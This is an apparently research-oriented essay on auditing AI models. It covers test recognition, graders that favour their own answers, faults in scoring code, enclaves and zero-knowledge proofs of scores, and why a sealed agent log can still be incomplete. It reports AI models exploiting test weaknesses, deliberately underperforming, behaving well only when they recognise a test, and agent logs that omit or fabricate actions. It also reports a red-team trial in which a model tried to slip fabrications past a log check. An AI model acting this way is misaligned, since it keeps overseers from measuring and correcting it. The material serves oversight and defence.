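If a model solves a hard problem and the auditor has ruled out cheating, that is evidence that the model can solve the problem, whether or not it knew it was being tested. Cheating is also evidence of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits make its time horizon uncertain, but they prove that it can find and use weaknesses in a test environment.

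Harmful behaviour in unannounced use is still evidence when the model can influence the measurement, and one authentic record of it is enough. Harmful behaviour in a test is slightly weaker evidence. It proves that the model can behave that way, but the model may have done so because it recognised the test.

When a system can influence its own test, the conclusions weakened are those that something is absent. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how companies came to argue that a model was safe to release because it could not do dangerous things, with low benchmark scores as the implicit evidence. Rising scores have weakened that argument, and even a low score is inconclusive because a model may deliberately perform below its ability. Chan, then at METR, expected companies to argue instead that a model could not do dangerous things while very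 closely watched. That is still a claim about an absence, and it depends on the watchers not missing anything.

If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests that resemble real use, an auditor can normally say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. Now suppose the model recognised 900 of the tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Only the other 100 tests are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the auditor can say only that it misbehaves less than about 3% of the time. If it recognised all 1,000, the results don't limit how often it might misbehave in real use. The auditor seldom knows how many tests the model recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

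The remedy for Volkswagen's cars was to measure them on the road. For an AI model, the equivalent is to examine a random sample of its real work, where it has no particular reason to expect a test. Such a sample can support a claim that misbehaviour is rare, but not that it never happens. Checking it requires a reliable record of what the model did, and the company operating the model usually keeps that record.

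## Evaluation instruments: tasks, graders and proof of what was run

Even an auditor who samples a model's real work needs a way to turn what the model did into a result. An evaluation instrument consists of the tasks, test environment, grader and scoring code used to do this. A fault in any of them can make a score wrong, and which faults matter depends on whether the score helps or hurts the developer. For example, if the developer saw the tasks beforehand, a pass is less convincing, but a failure still counts against the model.

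| Part | Before a pass counts for the developer | Before a failure counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The developer had not seen them | The question makes sense and the reference answer is right |
| Grader | Someone else has measured how many violations it misses | Someone else has measured how often it flags harmless answers |
| Scoring code | It gives a bad system a bad score | It gives a good system a good score |
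| Model | The auditor tested the version that customers get | The auditor tested the version that customers get |

### Keeping the tasks unseen

Outsiders usually test a proprietary model through the company's API, the interface that customers' programs use, so the company receives a readable copy of every task. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, argue that contracts and promises not to log requests cannot rule out tasks accidentally ending up in training data. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it examined.

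A held-out set may therefore stop being unseen the first time an evaluator sends it through an API. MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the evaluation firm Forum AI instead aims to keep about 65% of its tasks the same from one round to the next, so that scores stay comparable, and replaces the rest.

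Comparing scores on the old and new tasks can show when the old ones no longer measure ability. Suppose a test has 650 old tasks and 350 new ones, and the model can pass 60% of either without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised the answers to a quarter of the old tasks, it will pass 70% of them. Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than about six points, so the auditor would probably notice this ten-point gap. If it has memorised only a tenth, it will pass 64%, and a four-point gap could easily be chance. An evaluator can keep the new tasks as hard as the old ones by writing all the tasks at the start and drawing each round's replacements at random.

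How soon a task set needs renewing depends more on how often its tasks have been sent outside the evaluator's systems than on how old they are. A set that has run only on the evaluator's own machines can stay usable much longer than one that has been sent through several companies' APIs.

Forum AI publishes its grading standards but keeps its tasks secret so that developers can't tune their models to the tasks. Secrecy also stops developers from rerunning the test privately until they pass, but it prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for mistakes. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, suggest publishing a hash of a private test, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a task. If an evaluator publishes the hash before testing and releases the tasks after retiring them, readers can confirm that these were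 the tasks it used and check them for mistakes.

### Graders that favour their own answers

Evaluators often have more answers than people can read, so they use language models as graders. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models rated their own texts above texts that human annotators considered equally good. All three models tested could also distinguish their own writing from text by humans and other models more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at this, the favouritism rose and fell with the ability.

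Later work questioned how much of this was favouritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that some studies had each judge grade a different set of competitors, which obscures the cause. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how much more readily the judge voted for its own.

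When they repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the reported biases lost statistical significance. On a reading test, a version of Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time on average, but for other models' inferior answers even more often. But on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 22.9 percentage points. Self-preference is therefore smaller and less general than the first studies suggested, but an auditor can't assume that a particular model is free of it.

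### Two graders with the same blind spots

A developer can't normally alter another company's model, so using one as the grader protects against direct interference. But that grader may still miss what the developer's own model would miss. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as graders marked a wrong answer as right when they would have given the same one. As a result, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, and underrated stronger ones.

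Suppose two graders each miss 20% of violations, and the auditor investigates any answer that either of them flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of violations. If they miss exactly the same ones, the second grader adds nothing and 20% escape. When the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that escapes is

0.04 + 0.16*r*

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured such correlations by asking models to choose the better of two answers. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If missed violations are correlated to the same degree, both graders in the example would miss about 13% of violations. Using models from different vendors made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different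 companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

Adding graders helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges from five small open models, using two prompts for each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges. On a second dataset, which concerned safety, the three leading models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

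Errors overlapped much less between leading and small models, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were right on only about two-thirds of the 400 pairs. A mixed panel of eleven models was right on 91.5% of those pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Nobody has shown that shared training data is the main cause of the overlap, though it is an obvious explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. The possible causes it lists include shared training, overly literal reading and unstated conventions, and the paper says its data cannot separate them.

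An auditor can measure how much two graders' errors overlap by giving both graders the same 200 answers that people have already identified as violations. If each grader misses 40, they should share about 8 misses if their errors are independent, about 26 if the correlation is 0.56, and all 40 if their errors coincide. The auditor also needs to know whether the developer trained its model against either grader, since the model may then have learned to produce violations that the grader misses.

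### Tracing a grader to an outside standard

Engineers calibrate an instrument by comparing it with a reference. For example, an inspector tests a shopkeeper's scale with reference weights that the shopkeeper does not keep. A laboratory has compared those weights with more accurate ones, and the chain of comparisons continues up to a national standard. Each comparison adds a known amount of uncertainty. Metrologists call this unbroken chain traceability, and ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires laboratories to document it.

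The closest thing AI evaluation has to a physical standard like the kilogram is a set of answers that human experts have labelled. At Forum AI, staff turn interviews with senior experts into written standards, outside specialists use the standards to label answers, and engineers adjust an automated judge until it reproduces the labels. The written standards stay fixed during the last step, so the engineers cannot make the judge look better by changing what counts as correct.

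Forum AI first applied its judge to AI answers about the news, where the judge's F1 score against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. Agreement among the experts ranged from 0.69 to 0.83, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so even the consensus used as the reference is uncertain. AI developers don't control this process, but Forum AI wrote the standards, holds the tasks and reports its own judge's accuracy.

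A grader's raw count of violations can be badly off unless it is corrected against labelled examples. Suppose a grader flags 5% of a model's answers. On labelled examples, it missed 20% of 200 violations and wrongly flagged 2% of 1,000 harmless answers. The corrected share of violations is then (0.05 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. But the 2% is an estimate, and the actual rate could plausibly be from about 1.1% to 2.9%. That uncertainty alone means the true share of violations could lie between about 2.8% and 4.9%. If the developer picked the labelled examples, it could choose ones that make the grader look more or less strict than it is, which would make the corrected share wrong.

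### Faults in the auditor's own code

An instrument can also be wrong when the developer has no influence over it. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe five kinds of fault they found in their own software for checking five safety benchmarks. They edited the benchmark questions and tested whether the scores of two small open models changed when they should. Nearly every fault produced a number that looked normal.

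When the researchers relabelled the answer options, none of the questions in two benchmarks changed, because the scoring program built its prompts separately and did not use the new labels. The unchanged scores would have looked like evidence that the benchmarks were robust. Another program, which searched the models' replies for an answer, could extract one from only 44% of one model's replies to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and counted the rest as wrong.

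Several faults came from misreading how a benchmark worked. CrowS-Pairs pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. The software treated the stereotype as the correct choice, so a score of 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, meant the model had chosen the stereotype almost every time. In a version of TruthfulQA, the correct options always came first, and one model scored a perfect 1.000.

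The researchers introduced another scoring fault while fixing the one that ignored edits. On ToxiGen, a test of whether models recognise hateful text, the new scorer looked for two labels among the model's fifty most likely next tokens. Usually neither label was among them, so the scorer defaulted to the more common answer. The researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

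The remaining kinds of fault concern uncertainty and interpretation. One program calculated margins of error as if each edited question were unrelated to its original, which makes the margins unreliable. On BBQ, a test of social bias, changing the demographic group in a question had no measurable effect on one model's answers. This could mean that the model was fair or that it was guessing, and its score of 34% on three-option questions was close to chance.

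This is one case study, so it does not show how common such faults are. The researchers ask auditors to publish a history of every fault they found, including how they found it and how much it changed the result. Auditors can catch some scoring faults with less effort by testing simple programs when they already know what those programs should score. A program that always chooses the first option should do no better than chance on TruthfulQA, but in this case it would have scored 100%. One that always chooses the stereotype should get the worst possible score on CrowS-Pairs, but it would have got the best.

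### Running a test inside an enclave

Sound tasks and scoring code are of little use if the developer runs them on a different model from the one it names. An auditor could prevent this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). An alternative is to run the model in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside.

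Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, and Trask and colleagues use enclaves in broadly the same way:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the software that the enclave will run. If it is open source and builds identically every time, each of them can work out its hash independently.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip records the hash of each layer of software. It signs the list with a secret key based on numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip.
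3. Both parties check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expected. Each also sends a random number for the chip to include, which proves that the report is not an old one.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tasks. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave runs the test. In *Attestable Audits*, it then signs a statement linking the hashes of the weights, the test code and the tasks to the score, and publishes the statement in a public log.

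Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to four bits per weight, in an enclave without a graphics processor. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, so 100 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 15 hours. The cost was $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics processor. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches its cost for an ordinary processor without an enclave.)

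Newer hardware has nearly eliminated this overhead. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that enclaves on graphics processors add less than 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still reported, as a central limitation, that such enclaves could not span several processors. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) was describing systems that encrypt the links between processors.

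The main remaining difficulty is whom the auditor has to trust. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret AILuminate prompts. AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, encrypted the prompts and graded the outputs, so Google was not supposed to see either. But Google owned the model, its cloud hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI also had to accept some proprietary Google code it could not fully inspect, and nobody outside Google could rebuild the operating system to check its hash.

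The pilot therefore showed that two organisations can bring a secret model and a secret test together, but it left the evidence under Google's control. A different cloud company would be a better host, although the auditor would still have to trust the chip manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that newer enclaves have gained speed by giving up some resistance to physical attacks, which is a poor trade-off if the machine is in the developer's own building.

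### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it, and it does not depend on trusted hardware. South and colleagues use one to prove a model's score:

1. The developer converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct run must satisfy, and publishes a hash of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the test in the usual way and saves the inputs and outputs.
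3. For each output, it computes a proof that secret weights with the published hash produce this output from this input.
4. It publishes the proofs, or combines them into a single proof of the score that hides the individual answers.
5. Anyone can check the result without seeing the weights.

Checking a calculation can be much quicker than repeating it. In systems such as the one Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, the developer encodes the run as polynomials and commits to them, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so with about 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false calculation almost certainly fails. Solberg bounds the chance that a false proof survives any one round of checking at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

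Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, but the size of model that researchers can handle has grown quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM, a 2024 system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives those for FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026.

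| System | Model | Parameters | Cost of proving |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds per inference |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, 41 to 50 times as long as running the model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second, 72 to 94 times the usual GPU time |

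Proving a short safety test is now affordable. With Sable, proving 100 requests of 4,096 tokens each would cost about $6.40, and checking the proofs would take roughly half an hour on one processor core. But Sable suits open models, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

FlashProve hides the weights, but it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a long agent run needs. By default, each proof covers only the next token after a given text. An optional setting covers a whole reply but uses a looser criterion. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that a reply someone has cut short would still pass.

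An auditor has to trust the program that checks the proofs, but doesn't have to trust Anthropic to run the prover honestly. Anthropic published two versions of the checking program, a fast one and one written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Anthropic does not promise that the two versions exactly match each other or the written protocol.

Both systems use a whole-number version of the model for their proofs, because ordinary rounding can vary between runs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. A proven score therefore applies to the whole-number version, and the original could score differently.

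### What the proofs leave open

An enclave or a proof can establish that particular code ran on particular weights and produced a particular score, but not that customers get those weights. Schnabl and colleagues would have the company serve its model from an enclave that runs only weights whose hash matches that of the evaluated weights. South and colleagues would let customers challenge the company to prove which model produced an answer they had already received. If a company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 60 random challenges that it could not predict would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests.

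A matching hash of the weights doesn't verify the instructions, filters and tools around the model, which can differ between the test and the service. A valid proof also doesn't rule out unpublished runs with worse results, so the auditor needs to keep control of the tasks or require a log of every run.

A proof also cannot make a bad test good. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof covering the faulty CrowS-Pairs scorer would have certified the misleading 0.99. A proof also would not reveal that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, even if customers get exactly the tested weights.

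## Agent logs: unaltered is not the same as complete

A proof can establish which model produced a test score, but people usually have to rely on an agent's log to learn what it did at work. Some logs are sealed, for example with checksums and signatures, to show that nobody has changed the entries since. A log can pass all of these checks and still omit an important action.

### How an agent's log comes about

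A language model only produces text, so the harness has to carry out its requests. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, describe the loop that an agent's software runs:

1. The harness starts a list of messages with its own instructions and the user's request.
2. It sends the list to the model and adds the model's reply.
3. If the reply asks for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the output.
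4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.
5. It sends a final answer to the user.

The log is essentially a saved copy of this list. The harness writes every line, including those that seem to come from elsewhere. If the log contains a test program's report that all tests passed, the harness received that report and copied it in. The saved log can also differ from what happened in the loop. For example, SWE-agent rejected some of the model's replies and did not save them.

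In sixteen frameworks, Dai and colleagues found no record that an outsider could check. Three came closest, keeping a log that the software only adds to and never rewrites. One of the three also had a checksum, which the software calculates itself. Two people re-judged a sample of the language model's other verdicts on the frameworks and agreed with 26 of 33, just short of the researchers' 80% standard, so the researchers dropped those other findings. The sample did not include the finding about checkable records.

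### What a seal protects

In a hash chain, every entry carries a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous entry's fingerprint. A change to one entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. Take an agent that pays out $40, $75 and $25, and a toy rule for fingerprints: multiply the previous one by 7, add the payment, and keep the last two digits. Starting from zero, the fingerprints are 40, 55 and 10. If someone later changes the $75 to $15, they become 40, 95 and 90, and anyone who kept a copy of the original 10 will notice. (Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find two entries with the same fingerprint.)

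A hash chain alone does not stop whoever keeps the log from changing an entry and recalculating every fingerprint from that point on. A digital signature stops outsiders from doing this, because only the holder of a secret key can sign the new fingerprints. But the measured party often holds the key to its own log. With outside timestamps, the measured party regularly sends its latest fingerprint to another organisation, which records it with the time. After that, the measured party cannot pass off a different version of the earlier entries as the original. The other organisation sees only the fingerprint, not the log entries.

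None of this helps if the harness never records the $75 payment. The log then has two entries, with fingerprints 40 and 5. The harness signs the last fingerprint, 5, and sends it for a timestamp, and every later check succeeds.

| | Complete log | Payment changed after sealing | Payment never logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | $40, $75, $25 | $40, $15, $25 | $40, $25 |
| Fingerprints | 40, 55, 10 | 40, 95, 90 | 40, 5 |
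| Fingerprint held outside | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Result of the check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if every relevant event has an entry. A seal can show only integrity, because an event that was never entered has no effect on the fingerprints. Zhao uses the same-records lemma to show that if the audited party could have left out a violation, no signature, hash chain or outside timestamp on its own entries can justify the verdict "supported". For example, the altered copy of aider had a hash chain that verified on all 28 of its false records.

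Seals work well against tampering after the fact. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the changes to the last entry because no later fingerprint depended on it. Sealing the events in batches closed this gap. Only a comparison with externally published fingerprints exposed a second, internally consistent version of the log prepared for a different reader. All these attacks changed or replaced entries that the recorder had already written, and the researchers explicitly exclude completeness from their goals.

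They published the fingerprints on a blockchain, which suits disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust with the log. At one event per second and one fingerprint per 100 events, an intruder would have less than two minutes to rewrite entries before the next fingerprint was published. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Within one company, or between firms that already share an auditor, an ordinary timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper.

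The short interval matters because people often find out only later which entries are important. An operator who learns of a complaint on Friday can no longer remove the record of a payment made on Monday. The operator would have had to leave it out on Monday, before knowing that anyone would ask. But a harness that is faulty, or programmed to leave out a certain kind of event, can omit entries whether or not anyone expects questions about them.

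*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, rates a log's integrity as 0 if it has no protection, 1 if it is append-only, 2 if it is hash-chained and 3 if it is signed. It separately measures what share of the relevant actions the log contains, and an auditor needs both figures. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent sent any other emails would get better evidence from an unsealed delivery log kept by another team than from a signed log produced by the agent's own harness.

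### The external-email case

Zhao's hypothetical case of a firm's document agent shows how an auditor can combine logs written by different systems. The claim to be checked is that, before the agent sent any email with an attachment in March, a person approved its recipient and file, as policy P-7 requires. The agent's configuration lets it email any address and includes an approval step, but cannot settle the claim because it contains no record of any email. The auditor therefore needs the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail gateway.

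| Email | Agent's log | Other writers' logs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Names a permission | Server: a person approved this recipient and file at 10:02:11. Gateway: delivered the same file at 10:02:15 | Complied |
| 6 March, to a press address | User's confirmation in the chat window, no permission | Server: complete log, no matching permission. Gateway: delivered | Violated P-7, which contradicts the claim |
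| Email with an incomplete entry | No permission, and no identifier linking it to other logs | Server: log for that hour missing | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry | Server: no matching permission. Gateway: delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The agent's log entry shows that it sent the press email, and the audited side had little reason to invent an entry that counts against it. The confirmation in the chat window does not establish that the email was authorized, because the agent's own interface recorded it. Under AIMS, a draft standard for agents' identities and permissions that Zhao uses in the case, such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

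Reporting a violation for the email with the incomplete entry would confuse a gap in the records with a person's failure to act. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a separate finding, so that a firm cannot escape criticism altogether by losing inconvenient records.

A log can be unaltered and still incomplete. The agent's log passes its signature and hash-chain checks, but it contains three external emails with attachments and the gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that the harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor could tell which of these happened if the gateway recorded which program submitted each message.

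The person approved the compliant email of 4 March three seconds before the agent sent it, but no log can show whether they had read the attachment.

Zhao has not tried the method on real agents, but proposes a test that would delete fields, entries or a whole log from complete records with known violations, then count how often auditors reach a wrong verdict.

### Reading a log without a second record

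An auditor who has only the harness's log may not be able to spot what is wrong by reading it carefully, because the models and people that Dai and colleagues tested were poor at telling altered records from clean ones. The researchers also asked two models whether aider's logs were faithful to what had happened.

Neither model could tell a log with a missing reply from a complete one. The first flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest logs. The second flagged 8 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. The first model did better with invented sentences, flagging all 14 logs that contained one. The second flagged 11 of those 14, the same rate as for honest logs.

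What the researchers asked made a large difference. When they asked the better model only what had happened in each run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. A reader who uses a log to reconstruct an incident, without asking whether it is true, may pass on a falsehood.

The models also overrated their own evidence by a large margin compared with the support they actually had. By the researchers' mechanical rule, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' citations rested on something other than the agent's own words, but the models put the figures at 87%, 96% and 94%. Even the rule's figures are generous, because they include tool output that the harness had copied into its log. Only 16% to 22% of citations rested on material written outside the harness, namely the failing test at the start and the code changes at the end. The researchers had supplied both,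 and so determined what could count as outside evidence. An auditor of a real agent may have less.

### Comparing two accounts

In the payment example, a bank statement would expose the missing $75. The auditor can check that every payment on the statement appears in the agent's log, which finds omissions, and that every payment in the log appears on the statement, which finds invented payments. Either check also reveals a changed amount.

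Dai and colleagues built a similar second writer for programming agents. A harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so they recorded both. A logging program between the harness and the model saves every request and reply. Another record lists every program that starts and every file that changes on the computer where the agent works. Together these form a ledger that the harness cannot write to, with its own hash chain and outside timestamps.

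Software compares the two accounts mechanically. A short rule for each log format splits the log into pieces, such as one message, one tool call or one tool output, and the software looks for each piece in the other account. The rules exempt text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as an error message to the model, because that text would otherwise look invented.

The method caught all 28 of aider's false records. The researchers then tried it on logs in which a script had removed, changed or added one piece:

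| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logs used to write the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| Held-out logs in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 with those named beforehand |
| Three harnesses, another vendor's model, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

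The held-out test shows why the timing of an exemption matters. With every exemption applied, the method flagged 109 altered logs and one clean one, so a flag was 109 times as likely for an altered log. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it flagged 37 clean logs, and the ratio fell to about 3. Most of those 37 flags had the same harmless cause, which the researchers had already exempted for one format and later exempted for two more. The extension seems reasonable, but they made it after seeing the logs, so the count of one false alarm may understate how often the method flags clean logs.

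The test with all rules fixed beforehand removes this doubt. The check for inventions flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, in which SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. With no false alarms in 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. To confirm that the rules were not too loose to flag anything, the researchers compared 199 clean logs with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the method flagged every one.

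About 3% of altered logs passed this test, so an unaltered log was about 33 times as likely to pass as an altered one. That ratio is a rough estimate because only two altered logs passed, but it is far above the 1.9 for the model reader that flagged 49% of altered logs.

In another test, the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to get fabrications past the check. The model found one weakness, which the researchers fixed with a one-line change. The revised check caught all 50 attempts in the next round, but it also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness, where the original check had flagged none. The test used one model over two rounds, so it doesn't rule out other weaknesses.

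Simply giving a reader the ledger achieved much less. In the main set of runs, it changed how often the models named the agent's fault by no more than two percentage points. Most of what they cited from the ledger was again the agent's own words. The ledger proves that the agent wrote "the tests pass", but the auditor still has to find out whether the tests passed. The researchers did not ask models to use the ledger to look for alterations, so a reader told to compare the two accounts might do better.

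### Who controls the second record

A second record is weak evidence if the measured party can rewrite it. In the runs with fixed rules, Dai and colleagues let each harness reach the network only through the logging program, so it could not call the model unrecorded. Whoever operates the ledger could still change it, so the researchers also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in those runs. Every copy matched the ledger exactly.

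A firm that builds an agent on another company's model can offer that company's logs as a record the firm does not control. A developer that runs its own model in its own harness holds both sets of logs, so the outside record has to come from someone the agent interacted with, such as a bank, a mail service or a customer. For example, Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack by OpenAI's agents from its own systems without waiting for OpenAI's logs.

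The harness may also give the model false information, which will then appear in both the log and the record of the model's messages. To test this, the researchers altered a harness so that it reported failing tests as passing, both to the model and in its log. A model reader with access to the ledger was also misled. The false reports could still be detected from the record kept on the agent's computer, which included each program's exit code, a number that normally shows whether the program succeeded. Checking the exit codes caught all 11 runs in which there was a failing result to hide and flagged none of the 14 control runs. An exit code contains much less information than the full output, so this check would not catch every false report.

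These results come from five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks, each with a seven-minute limit. An agent that works for days across several companies' systems can act through many more routes, and nobody has shown that a ledger could cover them all. Dai and colleagues also designed the benchmark, the alterations and the remedy, so their results are a self-report. They made it easier to check than most by registering their procedures before the experiments, releasing the logs and ledgers, and reporting the predictions that failed. Of 59 predictions for the later experiments, 45 held.

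### Storage, privacy and a single point of failure

Storage requirements are modest. The ledger needed to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checked, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much because it kept every rewritten copy of some files. The delays are also negligible next to the seconds a model may take to reply. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues typically took about 48 microseconds per event, and Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action before allowing it.

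Privacy is a harder problem because a full record of what passes between a harness and a model contains everything the user typed and every document the agent opened. Giving that record to an independent party creates another copy that can leak. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For policy P-7, the gateway needs to keep only the sender, recipient, time and a hash of the attachment. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that the attachment was the approved file, so the gateway doesn't have to keep the file.

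Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the content of each event with its own key. An operator can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. This works only if someone preserves the encrypted content, since a published fingerprint cannot restore a lost entry. The operator still controls which keys to hand over, so the auditor should choose which events to inspect.

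Keeping less data also means that the record can support fewer claims. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the record cannot establish whether anyone complied, however many events it holds. For example, a log that omits recipients cannot show whether anyone complied with P-7, even if it covers every email. Firms therefore need to decide which claims they want to support before choosing what to record, because they cannot add the missing field afterwards.

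Routing everything through one logging program creates a single point of failure and an attractive target for attackers. If the program stops working, the operator can halt the agent or let it continue unrecorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the agent continue when it cannot publish its fingerprints. This is tolerable because the local log still grows and a later fingerprint can cover the new entries. Letting the agent continue would be riskier if the second writer failed, since nothing else would record events during the outage. A sensible compromise is to let the agent keep reading and drafting but hold back emails and payments until the second writer is working again.

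### Who writes the entry in the proposed standards

Several groups are drafting common formats for agents' audit trails. Many of these formats are proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone may submit a draft, and most of those below are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed. The formats differ most in who writes each log entry.

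Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Their first goal is to assure readers that a recording matches the actual conversation, and in their IETF slides they promise "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior". A signature can't prove this match if the harness made the recording. The format has a field for the name of the tool that generated the record, but it is optional, so a reader may not learn which tool that was. Birkholz and colleagues renewed the draft in August 2026 with the same goal.

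*COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses "witness" to mean a value that anyone can recalculate to check that nobody altered a record afterwards. The software that produces the record also produces this value, so the witness is a seal on the record rather than a second writer.

IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026) describes receipts for tool calls, signed by two parties or by the agent alone. A receipt with two signatures is better evidence if the parties have opposing interests, as a buyer and a seller do. But the draft warns that two signatures do not show that each party independently observed every field, or that the parties did not collude.

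*The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)* (Sergeev and Ikher, 2026) comes closest to judging a record by its writer's position. The July version limited the grade of a piece of evidence by how much of the relevant system the witness controlled. The August version provides rules for accepting, downgrading or rejecting a claim and leaves the record's format to others. These rules could help an auditor judge a second writer's record, but someone else still has to create that record.

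The Agent Flight Recorder sits in the path of the agent's tool calls, a good position for a second writer, but the operator runs it and could route some calls around it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, putting the tool-call gateway in an enclave so that outsiders could check that it was running the published recording software. That would make the recorder harder to bypass, but not impossible.

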